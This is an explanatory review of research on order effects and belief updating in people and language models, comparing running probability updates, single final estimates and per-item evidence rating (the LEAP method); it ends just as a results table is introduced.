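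The prediction of recency under running updates is well supported. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors judged whether a company's internal controls could prevent material errors. They read two favourable and two unfavourable items, with either pair first, and revised their belief after each item. The later pair influenced their judgments more. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency grew when conflicting items were further apart in subjective value, as the formula for the gap implies. Recency persisted after participants received training for the task. Experience may reduce recency more than training does, since *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that experience reduced it among auditors.

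The predicted difference between response modes is harder to find. Ibrahim and Shehata ran three experiments in which 120 MBA students valued assets from a detailed scenario. Mixed information produced recency whether the students gave running updates or a single final estimate, and consistent information produced no order effect. These results agree with the model's prediction for short, complex series.

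Results from long series contradict the model more directly. Pinsker (2011) gave students and nonprofessional investors long runs of company news, with the good news in one block and the bad in another. All three experiments found recency, although the model predicts primacy. In the experiments with 40 items, the effect was larger when the news came one item at a time than when it came all at once.

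As Pinsker's comparison shows, the way people receive evidence often changes along with the number of times they answer. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues, in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, asked 930 US residents how strongly they believed several psychological hypotheses, showed them invented study results, and then asked again. People changed their beliefs more when they saw the results together than when they saw them one at a time. The researchers suggest that people store individual results in memory and retrieve some of them when they need a judgment, rather than continuously updating a belief. If so, asking for a running estimate makes people update their beliefs as results arrive, which they would not otherwise do.

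### Criminal evidence and the story model

The order of evidence matters in a courtroom, where one side has to speak last. In American federal trials it is usually the prosecution, while English rules allow the defendant to speak last. Laboratory studies of mock jurors have found both primacy and recency effects.

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed an alternative to the belief-adjustment model. In their story model, jurors build a causal narrative of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it, rather than adding up items for and against guilt. The order of the two sides' cases should then matter little to the final verdict, as long as jurors can fit the evidence into the same story. Order within a case can still matter, because evidence that follows the sequence of events is easier to turn into a story. Pennington and Hastie found that this order led to stronger and more confident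 conclusions.

Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared the response modes directly. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Their case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. In the first study, 81 people judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and 78 judged it only after each set of four. Half of each group saw the prosecution evidence first.

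People who answered after every piece of evidence gave a mean final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. People who answered after each set showed no significant order effect on either measure. This supports the story model over Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of recency in complex tasks, although Qiao and Lagnado note that their case may not have been complex enough to overload memory.

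In the second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The final means were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, but the difference was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that recency arises when people process the latest evidence step by step. However, the study was small and could have missed a sizeable recency effect, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 15 points.

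At every stage, participants also said how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant was guilty and if she was not. Qiao and Lagnado used Bayes' rule to combine the ratio of these two answers with the participant's previous estimate, and compared the result with the participant's next estimate. People who answered after every piece of evidence were close to the calculated values at each stage. People who answered after each set were not always close, and when the defence evidence came last, their mean estimate was 50%, compared with a calculated 63%.

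The group with the order effect also followed Bayes' rule more closely. Both results can hold because the calculation is based on each person's own reading of the evidence. If people consider the prosecution evidence stronger when it comes last, they can update correctly at every step and still reach a different conclusion. Small errors can also build up over eight steps, because each calculation starts from the previous answer, including any error in it. Checking single updates can therefore miss a bias in the final number. The larger error in the group that answered by set may simply reflect how hard it is to say how likely four pieces of evidence are, taken together, if someone is guilty.

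Experienced judges can also show recency effects. For *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Everyone read six summaries of real cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating half, and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. In three cases they rated guilt only at the end, and in the other three they also rated it after the first half.

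With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the final rating was higher when the incriminating half came last, by the following amounts:

| Group | Order effect |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.21 |
| Judges | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 0.12 |
| Attorneys | 0.08 |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The extra rating did increase the order effect, which matters more for the choice of format. People who had rated the incriminating half gave lower final ratings after the exonerating half than people who had only read the incriminating half. In the other order, their final ratings were higher. Under the belief-adjustment model, people already update step by step in complex tasks, so an extra question should have made little difference. Wojciechowski and his co-authors propose that giving an answer changes the belief itself. They model this with the probability rules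 of quantum mechanics (without the physics), in which someone who answers "guilty" becomes certain of guilt and reacts to the next evidence from that state.

The participants filled in printed booklets, probably at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in order. A supervised follow-up with psychology students found both effects again in its first session. In a second session three weeks later, with slightly altered versions of the same cases, only the order effect reappeared.

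The two legal studies had different results for intermediate answers. In Qiao and Lagnado's study, the group that answered by set also gave an estimate halfway through, yet showed no significant order effect. The studies used different cases and scales, and Qiao and Lagnado's participants had to assess the evidence at each stage both assuming guilt and assuming innocence. This may have helped them weigh the evidence more evenly, but neither study tested that.

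Giving intermediate answers can also make people hold on to their initial beliefs. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which people who judged a suspect's guilt or innocence more often were less likely to abandon their initial belief. They also cite Carlson and Russo, who found that jurors with a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence in its favour. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may react strongly against it when later evidence contradicts it. Recency is the more common finding with running updates, but it can't be assumed in every case.

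### Conservatism and the neglect of earlier evidence

Real cases have no correct probability of guilt, so they can show that people's estimates are inconsistent but not how far people should have revised them. Psychologists in the 1960s solved this problem with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another has the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by a coin toss and draws 12 chips, replacing each one after it is drawn. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which makes the correct probability 97%.

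People typically answered between 70% and 80%, which covers only 25% to 41% of the required distance in log-odds. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards called this under-updating conservatism in *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966). They also found that people who answered in odds were less conservative than people who answered in probabilities. A likely reason is that large changes in odds look small near the ends of the probability scale. For example, moving from 97% to 99% triples the odds. Their experiment had a correct answer, so they could measure which scale brought people closer to it, which was not possible in the survey on human extinction.

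*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the large literature that followed. Under-updating is the usual but not universal result in laboratory tasks of this kind. Later experiments found that people tend to update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. This matters for running updates because splitting up a body of evidence turns one strong signal into many weak ones.

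People can also be conservative overall and still give too much weight to the latest evidence. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, describe both tendencies with two weights in the log-odds form of Bayes' rule:

log-odds after = ω₁ × log-odds before + ω₂ × log(likelihood ratio)

Bayes' rule sets the weights on the previous belief (ω₁) and on new evidence (ω₂) to 1. If ω₂ is below 1, the person underweights all evidence equally, which makes them conservative but creates no order effect. If ω₁ is below 1, they discount their previous belief at every step, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, so the oldest evidence loses the most weight.

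In one simulation, Ashinoff and colleagues set ω₁ to 0.88 and ω₂ to 0.51, with boxes containing beads of two colours in a 60:40 ratio. After eight beads, the first counts 41% (0.88⁷) as much as the last. Four green beads followed by four blue ones should leave the probability of the mostly blue box at 50%, but these weights give 57%. Eight blue beads in a row should bring it to 96%, but the weights give 75%. An endless run of blue beads would not take it above 85%, because at that point the discount on earlier beads removes as much as each new bead adds.

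The researchers tested the model in two online experiments. Participants saw eight beads from a hidden box, one at a time, and estimated which box it was before the first bead and after each one. Payments were designed to reward honest answers. The boxes had bead ratios of 90:10, 60:40 or 51:49. Many sequences were paired with their reverse, so any difference between the final estimates within a pair had to come from order or chance.

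The first experiment had 151 participants after exclusions. As the model predicts, their final estimates depended more on recent beads, and they changed their estimates more when a bead contradicted their current belief than when it agreed. The second experiment confirmed both results. The belief-adjustment model also predicts stronger reactions to contradictory evidence, but Ashinoff and colleagues offer a different explanation. They propose that people remember their earlier belief only imprecisely, so they sensibly give it less weight. Individual differences supported this explanation, since participants with noisier responses tended to neglect their earlier belief more.

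These experiments do not show whether asking for running updates caused the neglect, because all participants gave them. If the explanation is right, people with a reliable record of the earlier evidence would have less reason to discount it, whether they gave running updates or a single final estimate.

### How often forecasters revise

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose when to revise an estimate, and the effort involved affects their choice. In earlier experiments, people who watched coloured rings come out of a box and estimated the share of blue ones tended to hold their estimate steady and then change it in a jump. The Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* describes a later study by Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, in which keeping the old answer took less effort than moving the slider in one condition and the same effort in the other. Estimates were both accurate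 and clearly stepped, as in the earlier experiments, only when revising took more effort and participants knew that the share of blue rings would change. A steady estimate may therefore mean that the person has not changed their mind, or that they have but did not find the change worth the effort of recording.

Forecasting tournaments have the largest record of voluntary revisions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by the US government. As information arrived, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, and overconfidence averaged only 3 percentage points. They did much better than the bead and courtroom experiments would suggest,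 but they had practice, feedback on real outcomes and the freedom to decide which news to respond to.

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied revisions in the same project and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to stick with their first forecast or make rare, large changes. A manager could reasonably use this pattern to identify good forecasters, but it doesn't show that making someone update more often would improve their forecasts.

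Frequent updaters looked up more information than other people and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. Any of these differences could improve their forecasts, and someone asked to update as often without doing the reading would not gain the same benefit.

Tournament scoring also rewards people who keep up with the news. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who stays at 50% throughout has an average daily Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster moves to 90% when strong evidence appears after 50 days, and scores 0.13. This advantage comes from using evidence that the first forecaster ignored, and it might vanish if both had to give one estimate on the last day with all the evidence in front of them.

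Small updates may also result from accuracy instead of causing it. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct, and Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made small updates owed their advantage to their initial forecasts. Training both reduced the size of updates and improved accuracy, which is consistent with smaller updates helping to cause the improvement. But the training also taught people to consider how often similar events happen and to average several opinions, so it could have improved their forecasts in other ways.

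Moore and colleagues randomly varied training and teamwork, but not how often people had to update. To test whether required updates help, researchers would have to give two randomly assigned groups the same evidence, require running updates from only one, and compare their final Brier scores. In the nearest experiments, people estimated quantities rather than the chances of events. Two of these had professional jewellers price diamonds and car salespeople estimate fuel economy, using two facts about each item. Most were more accurate when they made an estimate from one fact and revised it after seeing the second than when they saw both together. In a later experiment, students who priced diamonds lost this benefit when they had to start with colour, which is a much weaker guide to price than weight.

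## Running updates and single final estimates in language models

Running updates and single final estimates are much easier to compare in language models than in people, because a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its answer depends only on its context, which is the text it has received and written so far. In a running conversation, the context at each step holds the evidence to date, the model's earlier estimates and its other replies. A new conversation can present the same evidence without any of the earlier answers.

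The timing of an estimate therefore affects models differently than people. A juror may have half forgotten the first witness by the end of a trial, but a model still has that witness's statement in its context, word for word. Any earlier estimates it gave are also in the context and can influence the next one.

Researchers can also collect running estimates by sending a separate prompt for each one. With ten pieces of evidence, the first prompt contains one piece, the second contains two, and so on. The tenth prompt is identical to one that asks only for a final estimate, so the nine earlier questions can't affect its answer. This is impossible with people, whose beliefs may change when they give an answer, as the study of Polish judges suggested. Separate prompts and a single conversation are therefore different formats for a model, even though both produce an estimate after every piece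 of evidence.

### The same coin flips in one message or many

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the old poker-chip experiments to language models in *BayesBench*. In the simplest of their four tasks, a model sees flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip by answering A or B. They calculated the probability of heads from the token probabilities of the two letters, and swapped the letters' meanings between runs to cancel any preference for one letter. They used coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

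If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After six heads in eight flips, for example, the answer is 7/10, or 70%.

The researchers delivered the same flips in two ways. In the single-turn version, each prompt was new and listed all the flips so far. In the multi-turn version, each flip came in its own message, and the model's side of the conversation contained only "Noted." after each one. Both versions ended with the total numbers of heads and tails, so the model did not have to count.

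The smaller models still gave visibly different estimates in the two versions. The gap shrank as models grew, and it was largest for Qwen 2.5 3B. For that model, Samanta and colleagues varied the number of flips per message and measured the average distance from the Bayesian answer over the three coins:

| Flips per message | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
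| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

Always answering 50% would have given an average error of about 17 points. Qwen 3B did worse than this with one flip per message, and only slightly better at its best. Its error rose again at 50 flips per message, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

Samanta and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from splitting the evidence into many tiny messages, not from conversation itself. They did not see the effect in tasks where each message contained a complete item, such as a paragraph of a story. They give these error figures only for Qwen 3B. For the larger models, the evidence is that the curves from the two versions lie closer together. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem for a small model that receives a log one line at a time than for a large model that reads one report after another.

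The coin experiment also does not measure how earlier estimates influence later ones. The researchers took each estimate from the output layer without adding it to the text, so the model's later context contained only "Noted."

In multi-turn delivery, the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The larger models may still have had a good estimate of the coin's bias. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. That strategy is right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for saying "heads" on a random 75% of flips. A model trained to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads.

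### Conversations that contain the model's own replies

In another *BayesBench* task, the model's earlier guesses did stay in the conversation. The model read descriptions of four types of film viewer and then saw one person's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. After each rating, it guessed the person's type and predicted their rating of another film. Its guess of the type then became its reply in the conversation.

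Larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type but not at predicting the rating. The scale for distance from Bayes' rule ran from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100 (no overlap). Llama's distance for the viewer's type fell from 61.4 at 3 billion parameters to 45.4 at 70 billion, while its distance for the predicted rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. Some distance was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used the full range of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. No version of the task left out the guesses, so their effect is unknown.

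The last two tasks compared reading about a case with discussing it. Models judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong, or how urgently a patient needed care. In the reading version, the facts arrived in segments, with neutral acknowledgements in between. In the discussion version, a second model played the poster or the patient, and the tested model replied as an adviser.

Discussion made models less likely to blame the author, especially early on, when the facts were still ambiguous. In larger models, this bias shrank as evidence accumulated. In the medical task, even with patients who described their symptoms accurately, discussion lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear change.

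The models' own replies are a plausible cause. In one case, Llama 3B told an author who was at fault that they had done nothing wrong, and that reassurance stayed in the context for every later judgment. But discussion also changed how the facts were worded and who presented them, so these two tasks can't isolate the effect of the replies.

### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did isolate it. In 2,000 questions, they asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was missing. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

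Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. With contradictory advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. The researchers also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule implies, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Positive numbers in the table mean Gemma was too confident in its first answer.

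| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | +21 points | 0 points |
| Agrees | +9 points | +5 points |
| Contradicts | +9 points | −30 points |

In the top row, showing Gemma its own answer without any new information raised its confidence well above the correct level.

The bottom right cell shows a separate error, which is overreaction to contradictory advice. With the first answer hidden, contradictory advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7 = 1.71, or 63% confidence. A move 2.58 times as large would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers when it should not.

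Seeing its first answer boosted the model's confidence. After the researchers subtracted this boost, contradictory advice still had twice the correct effect. The boost and the overreaction to advice largely cancelled, so final confidence was only 9 points too high. Someone who tested only this condition could conclude that the model handles disagreement fairly well.

Kumaran and colleagues tested why Gemma kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. Copying alone did not explain the effect. When they replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma rejected the wrong answer in most cases. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So Gemma gave extra weight to an answer because it appeared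 to be its own. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when the answers were visible.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a similar tendency towards consistency in numerical predictions. They gave models a few points on a curve and asked them to predict others, either one per prompt or all in a single answer. In a single answer, where each prediction could depend on the ones before it, the predictions formed a more coherent curve but matched the given points less closely.

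These results suggest that a model would be slow to revise its estimates in a conversation that already contains many of them. They do not show how slow, because Gemma gave only one earlier answer, which was a choice between two options rather than a probability.

### Where the evidence stands

Even a fresh prompt has to present the evidence in some order. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether that order matters in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. Their models estimated the probability of a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene, from the results of related experiments. The researchers placed one strong supporting result among nine neutral ones, in position 1, 4, 7 or 10.

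They measured the difference in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. A positive number means the result raised the estimate more when it came first than when it came later, which is primacy. The last column applies the difference to an estimate of 50%.

| Model | Difference (decibans) | 95% interval | Change to a 50% estimate |
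|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained as a classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | −1.6 points |

The classifier gives its probability through a separate numerical output instead of writing it. It had the best Brier score in the study but also the strongest primacy, so a model that forecasts accurately can still be affected by the order of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 gave the strong result slightly more weight when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear order effect.

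These effects are small compared with the 19-point gap between the two orders in the mock trial based on Sally Clark's case. However, that trial had evidence on both sides, while this test surrounds one strong result with neutral ones. According to the belief-adjustment model, neutral items don't change a belief, so the position of a single strong item should make no difference. The test can detect early evidence that fades or dominates, but not the effect of contrast between opposing items, which is the belief-adjustment model's explanation for recency in people. Igoe and colleagues paired supporting results with opposing ones in another test, but they averaged over both orders, which cancels any order effect.

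In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, evidence of varying strength from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence over three rounds and chose to convict or acquit in each. The evidence that most favoured conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

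Models convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. Much of the difference in the early rounds is legitimate, because models in the two conditions have seen different evidence. After the first round, for example, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the most incriminating evidence came first and 22% in the other condition. Only the third round, when models have seen all the evidence, is a fair test of whether order affects their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as primacy, with models discounting weak later evidence that contradicts their initial view.

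Most experiments on people with running updates have found the opposite. An attachment like Gemma's might explain the result if the models could see their first verdict, but every model gave a verdict in every round, so there is no comparison group that gave only a final verdict.

Lei and Cooper also found order effects in their curve-fitting tasks, where models predicted numbers without written reasoning. They showed the models the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. The models could end up with different predictions from the same points, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, always reached the same final state. The models' confidence also fell before recovering, although each new point could only narrow the range of possible curves. The fall came earlier when the most informative points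 came first.

### Two tests for a series of estimates

Testing for order effects requires at least two versions of the same evidence. A single series of estimates per question can also reveal faulty updating if there are many questions. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests that require knowing neither the outcome nor the exact strength of the evidence.

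One test checks whether revisions are predictable. A rational forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go. If forecasts of 80% fall to 75% on average when the next news arrives, the forecaster should have said 75% to begin with. To run the test, an analyst fits a line that predicts each of many revisions from the estimate before it. The slope should be zero. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, because high estimates tend to fall back and low ones tend to rise. If the slope is positive, estimates tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which suggests that the forecaster sticks too closely to an initial view.

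The other test compares how much the estimates move with how much uncertainty they remove. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

expected (new p − old p)² = old p(1 − old p) − expected new p(1 − new p)

If the new estimate equals the old one on average, the expected squared movement and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the expected square of the new estimate minus the square of the old one. Suppose a forecaster at 50% awaits a report that will move them to 80% or 20% with equal probability. The squared movement is 0.3² = 0.09 either way, and the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09.

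Over a longer series, the analyst adds up the squared movements and compares the total with the overall fall in uncertainty. Here are two invented series of five estimates:

| Estimates | Total squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 45%, 75%, 60% | 0.215 | 0.01 |
| 50%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.025 | 0.09 |

In the top row, the squared movements are 0.04, 0.0625, 0.09 and 0.0225. The forecaster swings widely and ends almost as uncertain as at the start, which is typical of over-reaction. In the bottom row, the forecaster moves towards 80% in small steps in the same direction, which suggests that each step was too small. Neither series alone proves over- or under-reaction, because surprising news can make even a perfect forecaster swing, and the two totals have to match only on average over many questions.

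A model can pass both tests and still forecast poorly. One that always answers 50% passes, because its estimates never move and its uncertainty never falls. A model can also fail without misjudging the evidence. If it starts at 20% on events that happen half the time, its estimates will rise predictably even if it weighs every later item correctly. Estimates can also move predictably because the experimenter always presents the good news first.

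Random variation in a model's answers also looks like over-reaction. Suppose each estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each revision then includes two such errors, which add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected squared movement, or 0.05 over ten revisions. The average fall in uncertainty does not change, because the first and last estimates are equally noisy. The slope also becomes negative, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to drop next time. Akke and colleagues point out that earlier versions of both tests could therefore label a rational forecaster as over-reacting, and they corrected for this.

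They applied the corrected tests to five frontier models that chose which experiments to run in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. The models saw the results of each batch of experiments before proposing the next. All five overreacted to new data on every dataset analyzed. Their beliefs moved most after the first results, and later updates were closer to rational.

The researchers inferred the models' probabilities in two ways instead of asking for them. A judge model read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to belong to the best candidate, and a second estimate came from the options the tested model chose. The two estimates agreed well, so an overemphatic style of reasoning probably did not cause the result. But the large first movement could partly reflect poor starting beliefs rather than excessive trust in the data, and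 the tests can't separate these explanations.

### Why some studies find under-updating and others over-updating

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found that open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters often moved their forecasts in the right direction when given real news, but much less than people did. Its test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a news item that appeared while the question was open. The models forecast each question twice, in separate prompts, with and without the news. The researchers compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the human community's forecast.

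The comparison may exaggerate the shortfall. The human forecast could respond to everything that happened in the meantime, while the model received a short snippet about one article. Software had picked the article for its similarity to a forecaster's comment, so some articles may have contained little news. The models also stated their confidence from 1 to 10, so rounding could hide a justified move from 60% to 65%. Yuan and colleagues also measured confidence by the average token probability of the whole answer, but that reflects the model's certainty about its wording as well as about the event.

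In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that models' belief updating can weaken over a long interaction. Three open models played repeated games against an opponent and had to work out which of two types it was. Under Bayes' rule, a given move should shift the log-odds between the two types by the same amount whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. The researchers asked the models to state their beliefs in words, and also estimated those beliefs by training a simple statistical model to predict the opponent's type from the models' internal activity.

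In Llama 3.1 70B, the internal estimates moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The other models and games showed a similar decline. The correlation between actual and correct updates also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Each prompt contained the full history of the game but none of the model's earlier estimates, so attachment to a previous number can't explain the decline. It might instead come from uneven use of a long history. By round 15, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those from the middle rounds the hardest.

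Igoe and colleagues, by contrast, found over-reaction in every model they tested. They compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Qwen3's updates without reasoning were about eight times too large on the log-odds scale. When new evidence multiplied its stated odds by ten, the actual odds rose by only about a third. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol over-reacted less.

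| Study | Evidence | Source of the estimate | Standard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Coin flips | Token probabilities | Bayes' rule | Small models too little, large ones often too much |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Advice | Token probabilities | Bayes' rule with stated accuracy | Too much when advice contradicts |
| Igoe and colleagues | Biology experiments | Mostly stated probabilities | Actual outcomes | Too much |
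| Akke and colleagues | Laboratory results | Reasoning and choices | Movement and predictability | Too much, mainly at first |
| Yuan and colleagues | News | Scores and token probabilities | Human forecasters | Too little |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Moves in games | Internal activity and words | Bayes' rule | Too little in later rounds |

Model size explains only part of the disagreement. On the same coin-flip task, small models updated too little and large ones too much, and the news study used only small models. But the most extreme over-reaction in the biology study came from Qwen3, a smaller open model, rather than from either of the two frontier models.

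The strength of the evidence probably matters too. Akke and colleagues cite work in which language models, like people, over-reacted to weak signals. Results about a related drug or a different cell line are weak evidence for a hypothesis, so the over-reaction in the biology study fits this pattern. The decline in the games does not fit it, because a move in round 15 was no stronger evidence than a move in round 2.

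The way researchers read a model's estimate can alone make the model appear to over-update. Raw token probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the log-odds of Gemma's answers by 3.3 to match its accuracy, which turns a raw 99% into 80%. Samanta and colleagues used the coin-flip probabilities without this kind of correction, so the larger models' over-updating may come partly from the output layer.

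The standards also measure different things. Kumaran's ideal-observer calculation used the adviser's stated accuracy. But the adviser was fictional and its answers followed the experimental design, so someone who compared the updates with the true latitudes would have concluded that the advice deserved no weight. Similarly, if the Metaculus community over-reacts to news, a model can move less than the community and still move more than the outcomes justify.

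Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on the choice between running updates and a single final estimate. Yuan and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues used fresh prompts, so each of their estimates was a final estimate on the evidence up to that point. Kumaran and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and varied whether the first answer was visible, but they gave the model only one piece of advice. The tests on biology results, trials and curves varied the order of the evidence, not the number of times the model answered. Only the coin-flip experiment presented the same evidence both in a running conversation and in a single prompt, but the model never saw its own earlier estimates. No one has yet measured the effect of the long, visible record of stated probabilities that a model accumulates when it is asked to update a risk estimate after every new report.

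## Rating each piece of evidence separately and computing the result

With running updates and final estimates, the model has to combine the evidence itself. In a third format, the model judges only how strongly each item of evidence supports each possible outcome, and a formula combines these judgments into a probability. If each judgment comes from a fresh prompt, the model never sees its earlier estimates, so it can't stay too close to one or overcorrect for it.

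### Three reports and a shared source

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a hazard is real at 10% and then receives three reports. Two of them are three times as likely to appear if the hazard is real as if it is not, and the other is half as likely. On the log-odds scale, each report adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds so far | Probability so far |
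|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2.20 | 10% |
| Report A | 3 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Report B | 3 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Report C | 0.5 | −0.69 | 33% |

The formula gives 33% regardless of the order in which the ratings are combined, so the combining step can't introduce order effects.

If reports A and B are news articles quoting the same briefing, someone who has read A would expect B to repeat it whether or not the hazard is real, so B's likelihood ratio is 1 rather than 3. The correct sum is −2.20 + 1.10 − 0.69 = −1.79, or 14%. Counting both articles in full more than doubles the answer. If B also contains some original reporting and adds half as much as A to the log-odds, the answer is 22%.

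The exact rule is:

log-odds after A and B = log-odds before + log(ratio for A) + log(ratio for B, given A)

A method that rates items separately uses the ratio for B alone in the last term. This gives the same answer only if the two reports are independent given the truth about the hazard.

### The steps in LEAP

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method built on this principle. The method starts after an AI agent has searched the web and collected a set of passages.

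1. **Prior.** If the quantity has a reliable numerical history, such as a share price, software computes the prior from that. Otherwise the model gives one from background knowledge, without seeing any evidence. A prior that drew on the evidence would count it twice.
2. **Separate ratings.** The model sees the question and one passage, but no other passages and no running total. It labels how far the passage supports or opposes each answer option, and names the passage's original source.
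3. **Likelihoods.** A fixed table converts the labels into numbers. On questions where several options can be right, "strong support" means a probability of about 0.85 of seeing the passage if the option is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5.7. An irrelevant passage has a ratio of 1.
4. **Safeguards.** The model can rate each passage several times, and disagreement between the ratings pulls the likelihoods towards neutral. Software keeps only one passage from each source.
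5. **Posterior.** The formula adds the logarithms of the ratios to the prior log-odds, with weights that depend on the kind of evidence. If only one option can be right, it multiplies each option's prior by its likelihoods and rescales the results to sum to one.

A reviewer can remove any passage and recompute the answer to see exactly how much that passage contributed. A written explanation of a direct forecast can't be checked this way. In one case, the model had to identify a cathedral from a list of clues. A passage about grave slabs raised the probability of the leading answer by 25 percentage points, and a passage about a rival cathedral lowered it by the same amount.

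### Results against direct forecasts

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a direct forecast, in which the same model answered after reading the same passages in one prompt. The table covers the multiple-choice questions, and accuracy is the share of those questions where the top-rated option was right.

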